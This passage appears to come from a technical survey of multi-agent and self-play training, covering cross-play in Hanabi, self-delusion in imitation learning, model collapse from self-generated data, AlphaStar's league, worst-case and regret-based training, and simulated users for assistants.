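Off-belief learning is no longer clearly the best method even for agreement between runs. It needs a simulator that can continue a game from an imagined state, and each level needs its own policy and belief model. In the Yokai results that Chirra and colleagues cite, level 4 scored 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 in cross-play, both lower than other-play's scores. In Hanabi, off-belief learning needs six levels to reach 24.32 in cross-play. A much simpler method, ordinary self-play with a strong bonus for keeping the choice of moves random, now scores 24.43 in cross-play and 24.48 in self-play.

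The same tests included partners that use human conventions. One column below shows scores with two bots trained on records of human games, and the other shows scores with Will-Hanabi, a bot hand-coded with the conventions of a well-known group of human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
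| Self-play with randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the group's basic rules | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The randomness bonus closed the gap between runs, but its agents played slightly worse with the human-trained bots than ordinary self-play agents did. Agents from its different runs use the same convention, which people don't use. Off-belief learning did much better with those bots, which fits its assumption that partners share useful facts, but it failed almost completely with Will-Hanabi.

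Claude Fable 5.1's programs did far better with Will-Hanabi even without a written description of the rules. The model may have recognised the setting, since the four models tested scored 83 to 89 percent on a quiz about these conventions. With the description, its programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. The programs were weaker players overall, probably because beliefs that depend on a long sequence of moves are hard to write as code.

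To combine the strengths of both approaches, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play with the randomness bonus and a penalty for departing from the moves that a coding agent's program would choose. The program contained the group's rules, and the network learned the rest from experience. The network scored 24.14 with networks from other runs and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, which is more than Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. The written rules influenced which convention self-play produced.

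## When the agent writes both sides of its training data

In the training games described so far, the opponent chose its own moves, even when it was a copy of the learner. But a language model can write both sides of a negotiation, and a model trained on recorded games can continue them for both players. The opponent in such data does only what the model predicts an opponent would do. If the model then trains on this data, nothing in it corrects the model's wrong predictions, and the opponent's rarer moves can disappear.

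### Treating one's own action as evidence

Suppose a developer trains a model to continue records of an expert's games. Half of the expert's opponents were hostile, and the expert knew which ones from a source that the records leave out. It armed itself against 90 percent of the hostile opponents and 10 percent of the peaceful ones. A spectator who sees the expert arm itself should assign probability 0.9 to the opponent being hostile.

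Now the model plays in the expert's place. It doesn't know the opponent's type, so it can only arm itself at the expert's overall rate, which was half the time. Its choice therefore reveals nothing about the opponent, and the probability of a hostile opponent is still 0.5. But if it arms itself, the record of the game now contains the action "armed", and in the training data the opponent was hostile nine out of ten times when the expert took that action. The model therefore continues the game as if the probability were 0.9. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

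Write θ for the opponent's type, *a* for the action and *o* for the opponent's reply. The spectator conditions on the action:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

A player that chose the action without knowing θ should treat it as an intervention, written do(*a*):

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

In both formulas, ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities of all the types add up to 1. The second formula lacks the factor *P*(*a* | θ), the expert's probability of taking that action against an opponent of type θ. Before any reply, conditioning on "armed" gives 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and intervening gives 0.5.

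If *P*(*a* | θ) is the same for every type, it cancels and the formulas agree. This happens when the record includes everything relevant that the recorded player knew, so that no hidden fact influenced both the player's action and the opponent's reply. An agent that learns only from its own games meets this condition. The formulas also agree if the record states the opponent's type. Otherwise, a larger model or more records of the same kind will not correct the mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a perfect predictor of the expert's games would make it.

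### When the opponent's replies are too weak to correct it

Suppose hostile opponents attack in 80 percent of rounds and peaceful ones in 20 percent, whatever the agent does. If the model arms itself and the opponent does not attack, the correct probability that the opponent is hostile is 0.2, but the model's estimate is 0.69. After three such rounds, the correct probability is 0.015 and the model's estimate is 0.92, assuming the expert in the records decided afresh each round. The estimate rises because the model multiplies the odds of "hostile" by 9 each time it arms itself, but divides them by only 4 each time the opponent does not attack. The model becomes more suspicious of an opponent that never attacks, and so more likely to arm itself again.

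*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the delusion is large when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's actions, and small when most of it comes from how the world responds. In the paper's example, human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down on icy days. A self-driving car that imitates them without access to the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice.

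Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect with five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The best machine pays out on 75 percent of plays and the others on 25 percent. An imitator that conditions on its own actions treats choosing a machine as evidence that the machine is best, which multiplies the odds of that machine over any other by 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so the imitator grows more confident in the machine even if it never pays. In three sample runs of 20 plays, this imitator settled on a wrong machine twice, while one that treated its actions as interventions found the best machine each time.

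In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback in a similar problem, with 100 trials per setting. In settings where the imitator failed, it repeated its first random choice for 2,000 steps and was right in only one trial out of five. A slight change in either reliability could make a successful imitator fail. The version that did not treat its own actions as evidence matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

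A language model runs the same risk when it guesses a fact and then continues from its own guess. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, picks the name "Maxwell" at random, and treats Maxwell as the author from then on. In a related experiment from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted one sentence into a model's unfinished reasoning, saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. This is only indirect evidence of self-delusion, because the researchers wrote the sentence and the model may defer to any statement about the correct move.

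### Retraining on real replies and on invented ones

The expert's records contain actions and replies with the joint distribution

$$P_0(a,o)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

A model that has learned this distribution perfectly chooses its action from *P*<sub>0</sub>(*a*). If a real opponent replies, the type influences the reply but not the action, and the new records have the distribution

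$$P_{\text{real}}(a,o)=P_0(a)\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)=P_0(a)\,P(o\mid\mathrm{do}(a)).$$

Retraining on these games alone teaches the model the correct reply rates. If the model writes the reply too, it draws the reply from *P*<sub>0</sub>(*o* | *a*), and the new records have the distribution

$$P_1(a,o)=P_0(a)\,P_0(o\mid a)=P_0(a,o).$$

When the agent writes both sides of its training data, the new records follow the distribution it started with. A model that fits the new records exactly is identical to the old one, and so is every later model trained the same way. The same applies if a separate simulated user writes the replies but has learned them from the same records.

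| Agent's action | Attacks in the expert's records | Attacks by real opponents | Attacks in games the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 74% | 50% | 74% |
| Unarmed | 26% | 50% | 26% |

Invented games can also make the false link harder to correct. Suppose the records contain 100 games in which the expert armed itself, and 74 of them included an attack. Adding 900 invented games with the same attack rate reduces the apparent standard error from 4.4 to 1.4 percentage points without adding any information. If the developer then adds 100 real games with 50 attacks, the estimated attack rate falls only to 72 percent. Without the invented games, it would have fallen to 62 percent. Ortega and colleagues warn that this effect can occur when language models' output ends up in the web text used to train later models.

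Douglas and colleagues tested whether training on real outcomes helps, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game, and the other five changed. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches, even though it was guessing. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such. This corrected the model's belief about what it had achieved, and the divergence between its predicted probabilities and the true ones fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because retraining could not give it the missing part of the code.

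The estimate of 62 percent in the arming example also shows that adding real games to the expert's records only weakens the false link. To remove it while keeping the old records, the developer can mark who chose each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as two symbols, so that the model can learn a separate reply rate for each. The developer can also let the model act and ask the expert at each step what the expert would have done, but this works only while the expert is available.

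### How rare opponent moves disappear

The derivation assumed unlimited data, but a rare move may not appear in a finite sample. If opponents make a certain move in 1 percent of games, a sample of 100 games will not include it with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. A model that estimates probabilities by counting then gives the move probability zero and never generates it. If each later model trains only on games generated by the one before it, none of them will generate the move either.

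Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyse this process. If each generation trains on *n* games written by the last, and *P<sub>k</sub>* is the move's frequency in generation *k*, then

$$nP_k\sim\text{Binomial}(n,P_{k-1}).$$

The average frequency over many runs stays at 1 percent, but the frequency in each run keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 1. The move therefore eventually disappears with probability 0.99 and replaces all the others with probability 0.01. Larger samples delay this. If the move appeared *c* times in the original data, it survives to generation *k* with probability at least 1 − *e*<sup>−*c*/*k*</sup>. Their more exact formula gives a move that appeared once in 100 games about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten generations, and one that appeared ten times in 1,000 games about an 82 percent chance.

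An average over runs can therefore hide what happens in individual runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found a similar split in a memory that an agent writes for itself. In one setting, only 3.6 percent of 220 runs ended between the two extremes.

Unlike a model that only counts past moves, a neural network usually gives unseen moves a small probability, so a missing move can come back. But developers often generate text with settings that favour likely words, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that strict versions of these settings remove rare options from the data altogether.

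Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the model's output varies little and barely resembles the original data. They repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on text generated by the previous generation of the model. Its perplexity on real text, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly. They generated text by searching for likely continuations, so chance omissions probably explain only part of the decline.

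The damage depends on whether new data replace the old or join them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two cases for linear regression with *d* inputs, noise variance σ² and *T* examples per generation. The expected error after *n* generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

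When the old data stay, generation *i* supplies only a fraction 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. After ten generations, the error is 10 times that of the first model if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they are kept. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved in the same way. They got worse with replacement but stayed as good or improved when all the data were kept. (Self-Play Fine-Tuning likewise uses the original human answers in every round.)

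Rare features can still be lost when the average error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data when they trained image models on faces, but the models still stopped producing details such as glasses. In the game example, the one original game with the rare move stays in the data, but if nine more batches of 100 games all lack the move, its share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The agent would then expect the move only a tenth as often as it should.

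Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays below a limit, not that it keeps falling as the data grow. Their proof is therefore compatible with results that seem more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a training set that is as little as 0.1 percent synthetic can stop a model from improving further. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

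Counting how often a rare type appears may also fail to reveal the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image models on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, and altered some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. If the same happens with opponents, a data set could keep its share of "hostile" opponents while they lose the behaviour that made them dangerous.

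### Checked outcomes and filters

Many agents train only on their own successful games. Douglas and colleagues show an effect this can have, using a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among random players, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who started with one picked a heart later. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow it with two more and win. It chooses its first move as if a weaker player will make the later ones.

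Each time the agent retrains on its own winning games, the odds of a diamond start double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind if every action has a nonzero probability at the start.

Filtering also changes which opponents appear in the data. If a developer in the arming example keeps only the games without an attack, the share of hostile opponents drops from 50 to 20 percent and attacks disappear. When the model also writes the opponents' moves, it cannot bring the attacks back. Games against real opponents would contain attacks, but the same filter would remove them. In the padlock experiment, by contrast, the failures stayed in the data with the correct label.

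A filter that uses no outside information can reinforce errors. Some developers treat a model's most frequent answer as correct, and Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that this also rewards answers that are consistently wrong. They report that two mathematics models improved over three iterations of training on their own labelled answers, the smaller from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger from 45.3 to 50.6. Further training brought little or no improvement and sometimes lowered the scores.

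Models that set their own tasks can also repeat themselves. In R-Zero, one copy of a language model writes questions for another to answer. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), the share of questions that a language-model judge labeled as duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71 to 84 percent as training progressed. The paper's method, which aims for variety in the skills the questions require, reduced the repetition.

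Training on checked outcomes can still reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose research ideas, which the system then tried to carry out. Late in training, two ideas accounted for 119 of 128 samples. A model can learn from experimental rewards which of its ideas work, but those rewards give it no reason to keep proposing the others. Supplying several good options can help. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), language models that learned board games by imitation lost less variety when the data listed several optimal moves per position.

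The loss may not show in an agent's actions at first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes agents whose reasoning can degenerate before their behaviour visibly fails. None of these studies measured beliefs about opponents, but if a model with such narrow output also wrote its opponents' moves, those moves would probably be just as narrow.

### Negotiations that drift away from English

Language drift is an early example of the same problem in dialogue. Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues encountered it in *Deal or no deal?* (2017), when they trained agents to negotiate in English and then improved them through self-play. The reward depends on the deal, not the wording, so the agents can develop private meanings for English words. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) reports that Lewis and colleagues avoided the drift by alternating self-play with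 supervised training, and that the agents' performance improved greatly.

A correct record of which deals succeeded would not have prevented the drift, because the agents really did reach those deals. The missing information was how people use and understand the words, which human dialogues supply. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) kept that information in another way, by letting the speaker learn only to choose among sentences generated by a language model already trained on human text. This reduced the drift and gave the best results with human listeners among the methods tested. (Other methods anchor the whole policy to human data.)

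Less varied language does not always harm play with people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), self-play shortened dialogues and reduced their vocabulary in a partly competitive game. Long arguments often ended without a deal and scored zero, so the training may have filtered them out. The models still performed well with human partners, perhaps because players can score well in this game without negotiating in many different ways.

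## Scripted, flawed and adversarial training opponents

Games that an agent plays against itself, or writes for itself, contain only behaviour it already has or expects. To add variety, developers also train it against players that move at random, hand-written bots, bots with deliberate flaws, and adversaries trained to beat it. Few of these opponents resemble anyone the agent will meet after release, but they all affect its prior because they are part of its training data.

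### What each kind of opponent is for

Random players are useful because they create situations that competent players avoid. But an agent that meets too many of them learns to expect blunders, and takes risks that a competent opponent would punish. It also learns that watching the opponent is useless, since a random player's past moves don't help predict its next one. Randomly generated players that each have their own fixed habits avoid the second problem, because their moves in early rounds help predict their later ones. In one of their methods, Weis and colleagues first trained a sequence model on 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games between such players.

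Hand-written bots stay the same while the learner and its copies change, which makes training more stable. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) runs 40 games against scripted bots alongside 16 against frozen policies, and changes the mix of bots over five phases of training. However, an agent trained against scripted bots may come to expect the script. If a bot always retreats when attacked, the agent learns to attack, and will also attack a person who fights back.

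Training against flawed bots teaches an agent to exploit its opponents' mistakes. An agent wins more if it notices that a poker bot folds too often, but it gains little from studying near-perfect players. An agent trained against flawed bots may then expect every opponent to have flaws, especially the ones its developers thought to include.

Adversarial opponents expose an agent's weaknesses, as the attack on KataGo did, but training against them can teach the agent that others always attack. Training against opponents that always play their best response can instead teach it that others will give in to extortion. In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), agents trained only against such an opponent, without self-play, learned to extort it. Extortion works if the other side rationally gives in, but these agents didn't cooperate with copies of themselves.

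An agent with memory can hold all these beliefs at once and choose between them during play. This works only if the opponents behave differently before the important decision and enough of the game remains for the agent to use what it has learned. In poker, a single raise is enough to distinguish a player that raises 95 percent of the time from one that never raises. If the other player raises 75 percent of the time, it takes ten raises in a row to reach odds of 10 to 1, though the same reply probably works against both.

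### The league that trained AlphaStar

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest human league in the strategy game StarCraft II, above 99.8 percent of ranked players. DeepMind trained it in a "league" of 12 learning agents and their frozen copies (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). All 12 agents started from networks that imitated human games.

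| Agents | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or often their earlier copies while the exploiter wins less than 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit |
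| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit |

A main exploiter restarts from the human-imitating network each time it adds a copy of itself to the league. A league exploiter restarts with 25 percent probability when it adds a copy. These restarts keep both types looking for new weaknesses. Main agents never restart. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

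A main agent can learn from exploiters only if it plays them often enough. Suppose the league has 99 players that the main agent beats 90 percent of the time, and one new exploiter that it beats only 20 percent of the time. If opponents are drawn uniformly, the exploiter appears in 1 percent of games, and losing to it barely lowers the main agent's overall win rate. Prioritised sampling by the square of the losing rate raises the exploiter's share to 0.64/(0.64 + 99 × 0.01), or 39 percent. The share falls to 20 percent once the main agent wins half of their games, and to 1 percent once it wins 90 percent. Half of a main agent's games used this kind of sampling, so it would at first face the exploiter in about one game in five.

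Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one type of army. Main agents reached an Elo rating of 1540 without exploiters, 1693 with main exploiters and 1824 with both kinds, where a higher rating means more wins. However, 20 of the 57 test opponents were themselves league exploiters, which favours agents that had trained with exploiters. The experiment only compared leagues with and without exploiters, so we can't tell from it the best share of games to give exploiters.

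AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were playing, and the researchers note that the matches do not measure how well people could exploit it over repeated games. In *FightLadder* (2024), agents for the fighting game Street Fighter were still exploitable after league training. They had weaknesses that new agents learned to exploit, and people could beat them rather consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* improved on AlphaStar's league by giving exploiters explicit goals and training agents to model their opponent during play.

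Opponents from outside self-play can help even when they are not adversarial. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) trained racing drones against their own past checkpoints and a fixed pool that included drones unable to see the others. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the drones trained this way crashed less than drones trained against checkpoints alone, and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap instead of 5.06. Some of this advantage reflects familiarity with the test opponents, which came partly from the same training methods as the fixed pool. But the drones also did better in races against up to seven copies of themselves, although none had trained with more than three rivals.

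### Worst-case training and its price

Sampling the hardest opponents most often approximates a different objective from the average score *J*. Worst-case training, or maximin training, looks for the policy with the best score against whichever opponent is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\theta}\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid\pi,\theta\right].$$

The formula no longer includes the probabilities *p*(θ), so a rare opponent counts as much as a common one. Suppose an agent can either guard or trade, and its opponent is either an attacker or a trader.

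| Agent's action | Score against an attacker | Score against a trader |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 6 | 4 |
| Trade | 0 | 10 |

Always guarding guarantees 4 points. Guarding five times out of six earns an average of 5 against either opponent, and no policy guarantees more. An agent that maximised its average score would accept this policy only if it believed that half of all opponents attack. If only 5 percent do, always trading earns an average of 9.5, which is 4.5 points per game more than this pessimistic policy.

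Memory can reduce this loss. If the opponent's first move reveals its type, the agent can guard against attackers and trade with traders, earning 6 or 10 from then on. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds the same pattern for agents whose observations an attacker can falsify. Choosing for the worst case lowers their reward in undisturbed conditions only while their belief still includes several possibilities.

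*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies six agents that share a resource. At each step, an agent can claim it or yield. A lone claimer gets everything, but if several claim, a fraction *c* is lost and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the agent with the least so far gets it. Some agents may be free-riders that always claim. The others can protect themselves by always claiming too, but with *c* = 0.9 this wastes 90 percent of the resource even when there are no free-riders. If they always yield, nothing is wasted, but a lone free-rider takes everything.

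Savcı trained a policy that sees how often each agent has claimed so far. Without free-riders, it delivered at least 98 percent of the resource. When the policy had trained against a growing league of learned free-riders, a new free-rider trained to exploit it got 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 times when the policy had trained only against an opponent that always claims. League training protected less well against a free-rider that kept claiming regardless of what the others did, especially when *c* was high.

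When an agent has no such way to recognise an attack, more adversarial training can make it perform worse in ordinary conditions. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained a wind-farm controller against adversaries that falsified its sensor readings. The controller's performance with correct readings generally fell with each round of training.

Adversaries cause a further problem in cooperative games, where they can win by refusing to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, give an example in which one of the adversary's actions makes both players lose a point whatever the learner does. A pure adversary always picks this action, so the learner can't learn which of its own actions are better. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be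 a best response to at least one policy its partner might follow. This rules out sabotage but still allows the adversary to favour a convention that the learner doesn't know. The requirement changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, since hurting the other player is already the best response.

A similar failure occurs when the adversary chooses the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), worst-case training did badly, probably because the adversary chose levels on which the agent never earned any reward. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score against the same opponent or on the same level. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Samvelyan's MAESTRO applies this idea to opponents by training the agent on the combinations of opponent and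 level where its estimated regret is highest.

In the guarding game, the agent minimizes its maximum regret by guarding half the time. It then earns 3 points against attackers and 7 against traders, each 3 points below the best possible score against that opponent. When 5 percent of opponents are attackers, it averages 6.8 points, compared with 5 for the worst-case policy. Against attackers, however, it earns 2 points less than the worst-case policy.

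### Alpha-Kitten: strong against outsiders, weak against its peers

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, November 2026) tested the effect of fixed outside opponents in the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. A player who draws the one Exploding Kitten in the deck loses unless they hold a Defuse card. The paper compared five training recipes, each run once with PPO and once with GRPO, which measures each game's result against the average of a group of games. All ten runs lasted 1.25 million games and used the same random seed.

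In four recipes, the agent first learned to copy six teachers. Recipes A and A-plus used a rule-based bot and five agents trained with different algorithms. B-grpo and B-ppo each used six checkpoints from a single algorithm. Recipe D started from random weights instead. The agents then played against a league of fixed opponents and their own snapshots.

A and A-plus differ in one setting. Each time A-plus chose an opponent, there was a 40 percent chance that it could choose only from the 30 fixed opponents, which included the teachers, the rule-based bot and a random player. Near the end of training, A-plus played 58 to 60 percent of its games against fixed opponents, compared with about 30 percent for the B recipes and 3 percent for D. Ananda Kumar did not record the share for A.

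Each pair of the 20 highest-rated agents then played 2,000 games. These agents also played against four outsiders: the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, but as text.

| Recipe | Agents in the top 20 | Wins against random | Wins against rule-based bot | Wins against language models | Average rank among the 20 |
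|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 93.9% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 89.6% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 90.2% | 94.8% | 87.6% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | 1 | 85.9% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 18.0 |
| A | 5 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against every outside opponent but ranked near the bottom among the trained agents. Its training pool included the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models test generalisation to new opponents. Against them, A-plus won 7.5 points more than A.

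Ananda Kumar suggests that agents trained mostly on their own snapshots learn to beat strong players that play as they do, while fixed opponents prepare an agent for unfamiliar play. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that A-plus learned to exploit weak play. Both language models were weak. Qwen3-30B won half of its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66 percent. In the playoff, 17 of the 19 rivals that each A-plus agent met came from other training runs, so they were unfamiliar too, but they were strong and A-plus lost to most of them.

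The ranks make the loss look larger than it was. The undefeated champion, a B-grpo agent, won only 54.5 percent of its playoff games, so small differences in strength could move an agent many places. The champion also beat the language models in 92.2 percent of games, statistically level with A-plus, so an agent can be strong against both outsiders and other trained agents. All three A-plus agents were checkpoints of a single run, and a repeat with another seed could give a different order.

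The agents also received no record of how their opponent had played, so they could hardly tell the random player from a strong snapshot. They had to use one strategy against both, and the choice of training opponents determined the compromise between the two.

In *MARSHAL* (2025), by contrast, language-model agents trained against fixed expert opponents generalised worse to new games than those trained by self-play. However, the fixed opponents replaced self-play instead of supplementing it, and the test used new games, so the result is weak evidence about new opponents in a familiar game.

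### AlphaExploitem: learning to recognise flaws

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, May 2026) describes a poker agent that does have a record of its opponent's play. The agent trained against opponents from three sources: a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of its past checkpoints, and a set of hand-written flawed players, such as a "maniac" that nearly always raises and a "folder" that nearly always gives up. A transformer reads all the completed hands against the current opponent, and separate parts of the network process the current hand.

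They tested it on two very small versions of poker, Kuhn (three cards) and Leduc (six cards), with eight training runs per game. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, a standard betting unit. The best possible result is the average amount a player could win if they knew each opponent's policy in advance.

| Game and flawed opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best possible |
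|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as equilibrium play against both groups of opponents. Hiding the history cut its winnings by half or more in every row, because the agent then in effect played each hand on its prior alone. With only that prior, it won little more than equilibrium play against familiar flaws and no more against new ones, so most of the gain came from recognising the opponent.

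The gain carried over only partly to new flaws. In Leduc, AlphaExploitem's winnings were similar against familiar and new opponents, but it could have won more against the new ones. It captured about 62 percent of the possible improvement over equilibrium play against familiar opponents and 45 percent against new ones. In Kuhn, the share fell from about 92 to 37 percent. The new Leduc opponents were variations and combinations of the training styles, such as a softer maniac, so the test does not cover completely different flaws.

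An agent that departs from equilibrium play to exploit an opponent's flaw can itself be exploited. Against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, as did a version trained only on the league. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaExploitem plays robustly against strong policies. But an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses, so a flawed policy can also break even against it. In Kuhn, the maniac breaks exactly even against the equilibrium policy used in the tests, although an opponent that knew the maniac's habits could win 0.25 per hand.

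A more demanding test would use an opponent that pretends to be weak for some hands and then exploits the agent's response. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) ran a related test in other games, where agents that adapted to one opponent without an added term for robustness lost to a second opponent trained to exploit them. AlphaExploitem may have some protection against such opponents, since its past checkpoints also remembered earlier hands and could adapt to it during training.

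### When unrealistic opponents help

Alpha-Kitten and AlphaExploitem differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but memory is a likely reason why outside opponents distorted Alpha-Kitten's play and widened AlphaExploitem's. To illustrate the size of the effect in the guarding game, suppose attackers make up 60 percent of the training pool but only 5 percent of opponents after release. An agent without memory learns always to guard and averages 4.1 points after release, whereas trading would earn 9.5.

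Suppose the agent sees one opening move before it chooses, and that 90 percent of traders and 20 percent of attackers open peacefully. A peaceful opening lowers the agent's estimated probability of facing an attacker from 0.6 to 0.25, so it trades. After a hostile opening, it guards. It averages about 9.2 points, even though its prior is as wrong as before. It would never have learned to guard if the pool had contained no attackers.

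So a developer whose agent can observe its opponents for a while has good reason to train it against many unlikely ones, each in a modest share of the games. These opponents should have consistent habits and goals that a real player could have, and they should vary enough that the agent learns to recognise types of behaviour instead of particular bots. If the agent must act before it has seen anything, or can't remember what it saw, it has to play one compromise strategy against everyone, and every unrealistic opponent in training shifts that strategy. In that case, each type of opponent's share of the training games should stay close to its expected share after release, unless a rare opponent could do so much damage that it is worth being too pessimistic about the rest.

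## Language models trained with simulated users and with themselves

An assistant that answers questions or handles bookings also needs someone to practise with. Practising with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human. In other projects, the model practises against a copy of itself. Either way, the assistant learns what people are like from a model's imitation of them. In 2026, researchers began comparing both the imitations and the resulting assistants with real people on a larger scale.

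### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical version of the loop.

1. The developer takes a goal, such as making a text more concise, from a record of a real conversation. The simulated user receives this goal in its prompt, but the assistant does not.
2. The simulated user writes a message and the assistant replies. They continue until the simulated user ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges.
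3. Two other language models act as judges. They read the goal and the whole conversation, and each gives the assistant a score from 0 to 10.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the assistant, with the average of the two scores as the reward.

Write *z* for the goal, *u<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* for the user's message and the assistant's reply in exchange *t*, and *h*<sub>t−1</sub> for the conversation before it. With simulated user *U* and assistant π, a conversation τ has the probability

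$$P(\tau\mid z)=\prod_{t}U(u_t\mid z,h_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1},u_t),$$

and training raises the average score *J*(π) as before, with *U* in place of the opponent pool. After release, people replace *U*.

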